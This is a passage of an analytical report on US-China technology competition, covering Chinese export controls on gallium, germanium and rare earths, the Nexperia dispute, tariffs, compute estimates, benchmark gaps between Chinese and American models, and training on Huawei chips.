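China's hold on germanium is weaker, at roughly 60 percent of refined output. Companies in Canada and Belgium also produce or recycle the metal. When the controls began, the US defence stockpile held some germanium but no gallium. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that germanium cost almost $5,000 per kilogram in Europe, up from just over $1,000 in early 2023.

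The germanium layers in a transistor are only nanometres thick, so a chipmaker could pay many times the old price for the metal without raising the cost of a wafer much. Infrared lenses contain far more germanium, and their makers would probably run short first. New supply has to come mainly from zinc smelters and coal ash. Korea Zinc plans a smelter in Tennessee that would produce germanium and gallium, but not before 2029.

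### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry, which makes them hard to separate. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets. Chip factories depend on yttrium, and also on dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. Chipmaking equipment uses these magnets in precision motors and vacuum pumps. Scandium goes into radio filters for phones and matters less for AI.

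The United States imported all the yttrium, scandium and gallium it used in 2025, according to *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold*. These imports did not necessarily all come directly from China. China is an important supplier of 14 of the 33 critical minerals for which the United States depends most on imports, according to USGS (2026).

Toolmakers can coat parts with other ceramics, but these may wear faster, and chipmakers have to test any new coating before they risk expensive wafers. Motor designers can use less dysprosium if they keep the magnets cool. Qualifying either change can take many months.

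New rare earth mines often take a decade or more to develop, and separation plants take several years. In 2025 the Australian company Lynas began producing dysprosium and terbium at its Malaysian plant, the first commercial supply of separated heavy rare earths outside China in many years. That year the US Defense Department also took a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years to reduce the risk from a price collapse. In February 2026 the US government announced plans for a $12 billion minerals stockpile, which could be useful much sooner than a new mine.

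### Three sets of controls

China's mineral controls differ in scope and expiry date, though news reports often treat them as one. The table gives their status on 6 December 2026.

| Controls | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 ban | gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States; stricter checks on graphite | suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military buyers |
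| April 2025 licences | seven rare earths, including yttrium, dysprosium, terbium and scandium, to all countries | in force |
| October 2025 rules | more rare earths, some foreign-made goods with Chinese content, industrial diamonds and battery technology | suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China introduced the December 2024 ban soon after the Biden administration tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, but on 24 November the commerce ministry extended it to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

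Chinese exporters still need licences to sell gallium and germanium to American buyers, because the 2023 licensing rules apply to every country. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the clause banning exports to American military users or for military purposes also stayed in force. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), described the extension as a suspension of restrictions on the United States, "not an elimination of China's export-control regime".

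China introduced the April 2025 export licence requirements in response to Trump's tariffs on almost all countries. The one-year pause never covered these requirements, but China agreed at Busan to make licences easier to get.

The October 2025 rules would have reached much further into chipmaking. One covered certain magnets and other rare earth products made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of their value. A Japanese magnet maker using Chinese dysprosium could have needed Beijing's permission to sell to a chip equipment maker in the Netherlands. The United States uses similar rules to control foreign goods made with American technology. The Chinese rules also called for case-by-case review of exports meant for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for making the equipment that produces them. Every current AI chip falls within that range.

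On 9 November 2026 China's commerce ministry extended the pause on the October rules until 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The wider trade truce ends on the same day.

### What the controls have done so far

The April 2025 licence requirements had the clearest effect on trade. Exports of rare earth magnets in May 2025 were about 74 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data. In June, European car-parts makers said China had approved only about a quarter of their hundreds of applications. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week. Magnet exports recovered by August, after Beijing and Washington agreed to speed up licensing.

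Yttrium stayed scarce for longer. Reuters reported in November 2025 that yttrium oxide cost $270 per kilogram in Europe, about 45 times its January price, but around $7 in China. A gap that large suggests export licensing was blocking trade, since exporters could otherwise have made large profits by selling abroad.

China's controls on materials for optical parts are more directly linked to AI. In February 2025 China also began requiring export licences for indium phosphide, the base material for many data centre lasers. AXT, an American company that makes indium phosphide wafers in Beijing, said in January 2026 that it had received fewer export permits than expected and would miss its quarterly revenue forecast by several million dollars. The affected wafers go into lasers that connect AI servers, but there is no sign that the delay held up a data centre.

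There is also no well-documented case of a leading-edge logic or memory fab stopping because of Chinese mineral controls. Chipmakers had stocks, need only small quantities, and can outbid most other users. China relaxed the controls within months each time, so nobody has tested how long the stocks would last. A longer interruption would be more likely to stop production, especially if it affected yttrium, because few suppliers outside China could make up for lost Chinese supply.

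### Nexperia

The costliest interruption to chip supplies came from a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech. Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other simple, very cheap chips, mostly for cars, and packages about 70 percent of them in Dongguan, in southern China.

On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by a firm on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Wingtech was on the list, so the rule covered its subsidiary Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared the loss of important technology and production. A Dutch court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive. China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan.

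Carmakers had many other chips in stock, but they couldn't finish cars without the diodes. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output elsewhere in North America. China began exempting civilian shipments in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month. The company's Dutch and Chinese sides continued to fight over control and wafer deliveries into 2026.

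Nexperia's parts have little direct role in AI accelerators, and customers can switch to equivalents from other suppliers after testing them. But servers also contain many cheap power and control chips. The dispute showed that Beijing can use packaging plants as leverage, as it can with mineral refineries, and that shortages can begin within weeks.

### Tariffs, investigations and limits on foreign chips

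China's tariffs have had little effect on the AI chip trade. China has kept an additional 10 percent duty on American goods and suspended another 24 percent until 10 January, according to The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026). In April 2025 the Chinese chip industry association told importers to declare a chip's origin as the place where its wafer was made. An Nvidia GPU from a TSMC fab in Taiwan therefore doesn't count as American, while an Intel processor made in Arizona does. The two governments have proposed tariff cuts on about $60 billion of goods but haven't finalised the list.

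Beijing has also put pressure on individual companies. Its competition regulator opened an investigation of Nvidia in December 2024 and said in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the conditions of an earlier takeover. In September and October 2025, China also began an anti-dumping case against American makers of analogue chips and an investigation of Qualcomm. The White House said after the Busan meeting that China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies.

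Restrictions on 27 other American entities remain suspended until 10 January. Chinese companies must still apply for permission to deal with them (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). The commerce ministry says it will approve applications that meet its requirements. Beijing can therefore keep requiring applications, and collecting the information in them, while the penalties are suspended.

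China's limits on foreign chips in data centres cost American companies more. China barred Micron's products from critical infrastructure in 2023. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Together with Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports, this closed off much of Nvidia's Chinese market.

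China's limits on buying Nvidia chips do not reduce American compute, because Nvidia can sell those chips elsewhere while AI chips are scarce. The limits do leave Chinese data centres with fewer or weaker chips.

### Which country a chip shortage would hurt more

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Daniel Carey, who wrote the study, traced chips through input-output tables and modelled a disruption in Taiwan and an economic decoupling.

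An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other. Economists use it to count chips that reach a product indirectly:

**Total chip content = chips bought directly + chips in parts + chips in the parts' parts + …**

*Hidden Exposure* (2023), a paper presented at the Brookings Institution, showed that American manufacturers rely on China far more than ordinary import figures suggest. It counted the inputs contained in the parts manufacturers buy, as well as the inputs they buy directly. Suppose a machine that sells for $100 contains $2 of chips that its maker bought directly and $20 of electronic modules, and that chips make up 15 percent of the modules' value. The modules add $3 of chips, so the machine contains $5 of chips in total.

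China's high exposure makes sense because manufacturing accounts for about a quarter of its economy, compared with a tenth of America's, and its factories assemble much of the world's electronics. It imported about $386 billion of chips in 2024, more than it spent on crude oil. Bloomberg Economics' model of a war over Taiwan also projects a larger loss for China, with GDP falling 11 percent in the first year, compared with 6.6 percent for the United States (Insurance Journal, 2026). The ratio is only 1.7, but the two results are not directly comparable because the war scenario includes collapsing trade and financial losses as well as missing chips.

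The 2.7 figure is compatible with China's control of materials because the estimate is a good guide to who would suffer if chips ran short, but a poor guide to who could cause the shortage. An input-output table measures flows in money, and very little money is spent on gallium. The world produced about 760 tonnes of primary gallium in 2024, worth around $320 million at $420 per kilogram, or 0.05 percent of that year's chip sales. A standard table also groups gallium with other metals in a broad category, where a complete loss of supply would barely show.

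China could disrupt chip supply by cutting off materials to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but it would suffer more than its target because it would also lose chips that its own factories need. Beijing would therefore probably reserve a broad embargo for a crisis in which it already expected to lose access to those chips.

A ban aimed only at the United States harms China much less, but the material can still reach American buyers through other countries. After the December 2024 ban, American customs records showed unusually large shipments of antimony from Thailand and Mexico, which produce little of it. The licensing system helps Beijing prevent such rerouting because exporters must name the final user. The 0.1 percent rule would have gone further by covering goods made abroad with Chinese material.

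AEI considers complete American self-sufficiency unrealistic but thinks that reserves, more varied sourcing and second suppliers tested in advance could greatly reduce China's leverage. China's advantage should shrink faster for some materials than for others. Gallium looks like the easiest case because a few refinery units could meet American demand, while heavy rare earths will take longer. China is also trying to reduce its own exposure by making more of its chips at home, but it has much further to go on advanced chips.

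### How far retaliation has restrained the United States

The affiliates rule is the clearest case of American restraint. The United States introduced it ten days before China announced its October 2025 rules, and at Busan each side suspended its measure for a year. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the American suspension to 10 January 2027, when China's also ends. The rule would have covered thousands of subsidiaries, so by suspending it the United States gave up a simple way to stop blacklisted Chinese companies from buying through firms they own.

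There were two earlier cases. In May 2025, with magnets running short, the administration restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restrictions in early July, after the two sides agreed to speed up rare earth shipments. Later that month it allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the agreement on magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the change, so the minerals probably explain only part of the decision.

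The effect of Chinese retaliation on American tariffs is harder to judge. The truce may explain why the United States delayed its tariff on older Chinese chips, and China's tariff commission said in November that it would adjust its duties in response to new American ones. But Chinese retaliation has little to do with the delay in the wider American chip tariff, which would fall mainly on hardware from Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico. American data centre companies and the trade agreements with those countries more likely explain that delay.

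The threat did not stop the US from issuing a rule in November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* calls the rule the administration's biggest move on technology controls so far, and notes that it came days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. On 23 November the Commerce Department also blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, and six other Southeast Asian entities. The next day, China extended its suspension of the gallium ban.

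Beijing may have valued the truce more than a quick response, or it may be saving its response for the talks in January. Washington tightened a major control without losing access to Chinese minerals, at least for the first few weeks. The core limits on AI chips and EUV machines have stayed in place through every round of retaliation. Beijing's threats have worked best against sudden new measures that hit many Chinese companies at once, and less well against established or narrower controls.

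Rhodium Group still expects fear of retaliation to keep American policy somewhere between strict enforcement and deal-making. In its scenarios, if the United States enforced controls on smuggling and rented chips and withdrew H200 licences, its installed compute in 2027 would be 12 times the total available to Chinese companies, instead of 6 times. Fear of retaliation can't explain all of that difference, because the rental rule is already in force, Nvidia has already stopped shipping H200s to China, and smuggling is hard to stop even when a government tries.

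The truce expires on 10 January, and the suspension of the gallium ban expires on 27 January. The US Trade Representative holds its hearing on new tariffs of up to 20 percent on Chinese goods on 25 January, so Beijing can see how that plan is progressing before it decides whether to restore the ban.

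## Which shortage limits each country, and what follows for AI competition

AI chips are scarcer than electricity in both countries in 2026, though the United States has about eleven times as much installed compute as China. By 2028, electricity will probably be a tighter limit than chips in the United States, while China is likely to stay short of chips into the early 2030s. The best Chinese models still trail the best American ones by less than a year on most measures, so the large American lead in chips has not produced an equally large lead in models.

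### The scarcer input over time

| | 2026 | 2028 | After 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI chips, mainly because HBM is scarce | electricity | electricity or money |
| China | HBM | HBM and weak chips, about equally | logic dies, until stacking or EUV works at scale |

The main limit in the United States shifts from memory chips to electricity because new memory factories should open before most of the turbines and power lines now on order arrive. By the early 2030s that equipment will be arriving, and money may become the tighter limit, since the largest companies' capital spending already rivals their operating cash flow.

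A war over Taiwan would almost immediately make chips the limiting shortage in the United States again. A fall in AI revenue could stop companies from building before they ran out of power. Faster grid connections would delay the electricity shortage, perhaps past 2030.

In Epoch AI's breakdown of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia, memory is a far bigger problem for China than weak chips in 2026, but the two matter almost equally by 2028. Closing either part of the 2028 gap would raise Huawei's annual output from just under 1 million H100 equivalents to roughly 10 million, if SMIC could make the extra logic dies.

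After 2030, China's position depends on whether Huawei can stack logic dies in large AI chips and whether Chinese engineers can build a production EUV machine. Huawei plans to raise the transistor density of its phone chips from 292 million per square millimetre in 2030 to 400 million in 2031, but Epoch AI thinks this requires major advances in yield, tools, design software and memory. Electricity wouldn't limit China even in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030. A year's output of 18 million H100e would need about 53 gigawatts at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, less than a fifth of what Rhodium Group expects China to have available for data centres.

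Large legal imports of Nvidia chips would relieve China's shortage fastest. A new model design that needed less memory bandwidth would also help, because Huawei could then use ordinary memory in more of its chips, although Nvidia could use the same design.

### Three views of what decides the competition

McGuire argues that the American chip lead is decisive and that export controls should protect it. Blablová and Rahman also expected the higher cost of computing to leave China at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. Their best evidence is how far Huawei trails Nvidia in output and in performance per chip.

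Others expect China's energy and industrial scale to matter more in the long run. Rhodium Group comes close to this view, although it rates the United States and its partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing. It thinks China is competing mainly to put AI to use, through cheap models, robots and connected devices. The Chinese government's "AI+" plan aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70 percent of the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2029, targets that Rhodium Group calls vague. China also has a protected home market and makes many of the batteries, magnets and machines that robots need. But Rhodium Group says China needs access to foreign markets to profit from this capacity.

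Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* gives a historical reason to take industrial scale seriously. China began by deploying solar cells and high-speed trains that were good enough rather than the best, and large orders gave engineers the money and experience to improve them. The comparison is weaker for AI chips, because foreign governments didn't cut China off from the main tools for making solar panels. Extra electricity can't make up for restricted access to chipmaking tools. Horinger's planned expansion to early 2028 would double its power but raise its compute by only three quarters.

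A third group, which includes Liao, who argues for judging Huawei by its linked systems, thinks national totals are misleading. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, estimates that China has dozens of capable developers, compared with three American leaders. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) supports this view with a reported performance gap of 2.7 percent, even though American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion and China's was $12.4 billion. The investment figures exaggerate the difference in effort, because they leave out state funding and what large companies spend from their own revenue.

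### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), found a similar gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind, compared with about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, so DeepSeek could not have tuned its model to those.

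CAISI's estimate of how far China lags is more convincing than its suggestion that the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI may have a political agenda and that independent measures showed a roughly constant gap.

By summer, Chinese models had moved closer to the leading American ones. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the overall gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of website-coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces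 AI gap with U.S*.

Government testers found a larger gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the best American models on cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British institute, UK AISI, had earlier estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

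In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that by December no Chinese model was in the top ten of the index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had revised the index in late October, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering and more private tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the old version and twelfth on the new one, so its fall partly reflects the new tests.

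Percentage gaps also depend heavily on how hard the tests are. CAISI gives each model an ability score, and a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a given task:

**Ratio of odds = 3^(difference in score ÷ 200)**

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times the odds of solving a given task. Where DeepSeek solves 90 percent of tasks, GPT-5.5 should solve 99 percent, a gap of 9 points, but where DeepSeek solves 44 percent, GPT-5.5 should solve 91 percent, a gap of 47 points. An index full of easy questions can therefore make two very different models look nearly equal.

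The most reasonable overall estimate for late 2026 is that Chinese models lag US models by about six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) gives nine months as the upper end in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The lag is shorter for ordinary conversation and longer for agents that have to work for hours. 虎嗅网's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026) estimated in June that Chinese models needed another one to two years to catch up on long, complex coding tasks.

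### How much of the gap compute explains

If compute alone determined how good models are, China would be much further behind. At the end of 2025 the United States had about 13.8 million H100e and China had about 1.7 million, including smuggled chips. The ratio was roughly eight, and the world's capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year. A deficit can be converted into time:

**Lag in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(annual growth)**

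An eightfold deficit in computing capacity is equivalent to a 21-month lag, about three times the measured lag of Chinese AI models. Individual Chinese developers often face a larger deficit because many companies share the country's chips.

Compute could therefore account for the whole gap, and other factors must be keeping it small. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from what has already worked elsewhere, rent chips abroad, and design models that need less computing. Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) probably helps too, but nobody has measured how much. These effects are hard to separate, so there is no reliable estimate of the share of the gap that compute causes.

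Models trained with very different amounts of compute can score about the same. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, although it labels this figure speculative. Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later. Grok 4 had nearly 120 times the training compute, but it scored 147 on Epoch AI's index compared with 145 for Kimi K2 Thinking, and the confidence intervals overlap.

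This supports the view that efficiency matters and that national totals are a poor guide to the quality of one model. It doesn't show that compute is unimportant, since the compute figure for the final training run excludes the experiments that taught developers how to train efficiently. Efficient methods also spread, and an American company that adopts a Chinese technique can apply it to many more chips.

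### Training on Chinese chips

Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90 percent were trained on Western hardware. The first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024.

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next generation of models. Software was a large part of the problem. Developers have long complained that Huawei's software for programming its chips crashes and is poorly documented.

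It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train its next major model, V4, previewed in April 2026. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training. Cunningham points out that this could mean only the later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Most of that work resembles inference, where Huawei's chips are more competitive. There is no public proof that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for pre-training, the long first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words.

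The food delivery company Meituan provides the best evidence that a large pre-training run is possible. It says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. Cunningham estimates the computing it needed with a standard approximation:

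**Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens**

Training LongCat on 35 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates for a recent frontier model. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, so they can't have been Huawei's 910C or 950. Cunningham thinks Meituan probably used the older Ascend 910B or something similar. He calculates that 50,000 of these chips would have finished the training in about 33 days if they achieved 30 percent of their rated performance while running.

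Meituan says the run never had to go back to an earlier saved version after a failure. No outsider has verified this, and the company hasn't published how long training took or how much time it lost to faults. The account is still plausible and shows progress since R2. LongCat performs well below the best models, at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

A model like Kimi K3 would be harder to train on Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates it would need 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming the same amount of training text as LongCat. He expects this to take 50,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DTs about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, while 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory finish in five days. At its estimated 49-day pace, the Ascend cluster would take almost seven months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

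The final training run may also account for only a fifth of the computing a developer needs. Cunningham thinks a full programme would occupy 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. That equals 16 to 31 percent of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China could therefore support a few such programmes, but not one for each of its leading developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

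### Users, revenue and research

Serving today's users is a smaller obstacle for some Chinese companies than training. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder told investors that the company had access to about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that these chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most requests went to DeepSeek's smaller V4 model. He estimates demand from paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. Demand would soon exceed capacity if customers moved to AI agents or to the larger model, which needs more than three times as much computing per token.

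Open models also let Chinese developers reach users without supplying the chips, because a company in Brazil or the United States can run the models on its own hardware. This is an advantage for China, which is short of chips. Chinese models made up about 41 percent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, 虎嗅网 reports. But downloads don't measure how much people use a model, and developers earn nothing from free downloads.

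Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. A shortage of chips can't fully explain this gap, because at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned about 60 percent as much compute as those two American companies used. Low prices, free models and fierce competition at home probably account for much of the rest. Lower revenue leaves Chinese companies with less money to buy chips and pay for research.

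A developer with more chips can test more research ideas at once and get each result sooner. A team that finishes a training run in five days can learn from several failures before a team that needs 49 days has its first result. Rhodium Group reports that Chinese developers have repeatedly named limited compute as a core constraint on competing at the frontier. 祁 thinks the next advantage will come from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI. If AI agents do much of the research, a company's chips will determine how many researchers it effectively has. The American lead in compute would then matter more than it did when human researchers were the main limit.

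For this decade, the chip lead is therefore a better guide to how much AI each country can use and develop than to which country has a good model at a given moment. China's industrial strengths could still give it a lead in robots and factories, where small, cheap models are often good enough. But before the 2030s, those strengths are unlikely to make up for its shortage of chips for the largest models.

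### Do export controls help Huawei?

Liao argues that export controls give Huawei customers it could not have won in open competition, and that these customers help Huawei improve by using its chips. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose almost 14-fold, from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive has said that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the American restrictions.

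Nvidia's case for selling chips in China rests on the same reasoning. IFP examined a proposal to sell China a version of Nvidia's Blackwell with 30 to 50 percent of its performance removed. The chip would still have 12 to 17 times the computing power of the H20, so China would gain a great deal of compute even if the sales hurt Huawei.

The main reply is that extra customers can't give Huawei the HBM or working logic dies it lacks. Its revenue growth is also a poor measure of Chinese manufacturing, because its 910Cs relied on TSMC dies and foreign memory. China also wanted its own chips before the controls began, and a 2017 government plan had already identified AI hardware as a weakness.

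The two sides are often describing different controls. Limits on selling finished chips to China increase demand for Huawei's products, while limits on lithography machines and HBM reduce how many it can make. With both in place, Huawei has a protected market but too few chips to supply it. It might have been able to supply a large market if the United States had restricted only chip sales.

The controls have probably sped up Huawei's work on software and networking, and LongCat is some evidence that Chinese engineers are learning to use weak chips well. Epoch AI agrees that this could become a self-reinforcing cycle but calls it "still nascent". Chinese developers still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. If they began to prefer Ascend chips while Nvidia's were freely available, the argument that controls backfire would be much stronger. For now, the evidence suggests that controls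 reduce China's compute this decade but lead to a stronger Chinese competitor later.

### If the American data centre exemption ended

Ending the exemption from the January 2026 chip tariff would barely change the compute gap, because most new AI servers fall outside the tariff's performance bands. In a harsher scenario, the United States also drops the bands and taxes all imported AI hardware throughout 2027.

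The table uses the earlier growth projection, in which the United States starts 2027 with 36 million H100e and adds 57 million. The table also assumes that buyers have fixed budgets and pay the whole tariff, so a 25 percent rate reduces their purchases by 13 percent. China starts with 3.3 million H100e and is assumed to add 3.2 million, twice its estimated additions in 2026.

| Case | New US compute in 2027 | US total | China's total | US lead |
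|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 57 million H100e | 93 million | 6.5 million | 14.3 times |
| Exemption ends, bands stay | almost 57 million | about 93 million | 6.5 million | about 14.3 times |
| 25% tariff on all AI hardware | 50 million | 86 million | 6.5 million | 13.2 times |
| 100% tariff on all AI hardware | 36 million | 72 million | 6.5 million | 11.0 times |
| No tariff, 600,000 H200s enter China | 57 million | 93 million | 7.1 million | 13.1 times |

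A 25 percent tariff on everything would shrink the American lead by 8 percent, regardless of China's total. The United States would reach 93 million H100e five or six weeks later than without the tariff. Even a 100 percent tariff would leave the lead at about the same ratio as at the end of 2026.

The real effect would probably be smaller, because the largest American companies are likely to pay more rather than buy fewer chips. Some would build data centers in other countries instead, which would reduce the compute located in the United States but not the compute American companies control. Export controls would also keep most of the chips they did not buy from going to China.

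Letting the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong into mainland China would narrow the US lead about as much as the 25 percent tariff. Because China starts with so little computing capacity, a modest number of imported chips changes the ratio of US to Chinese capacity as much as a tax on the whole American build-out.
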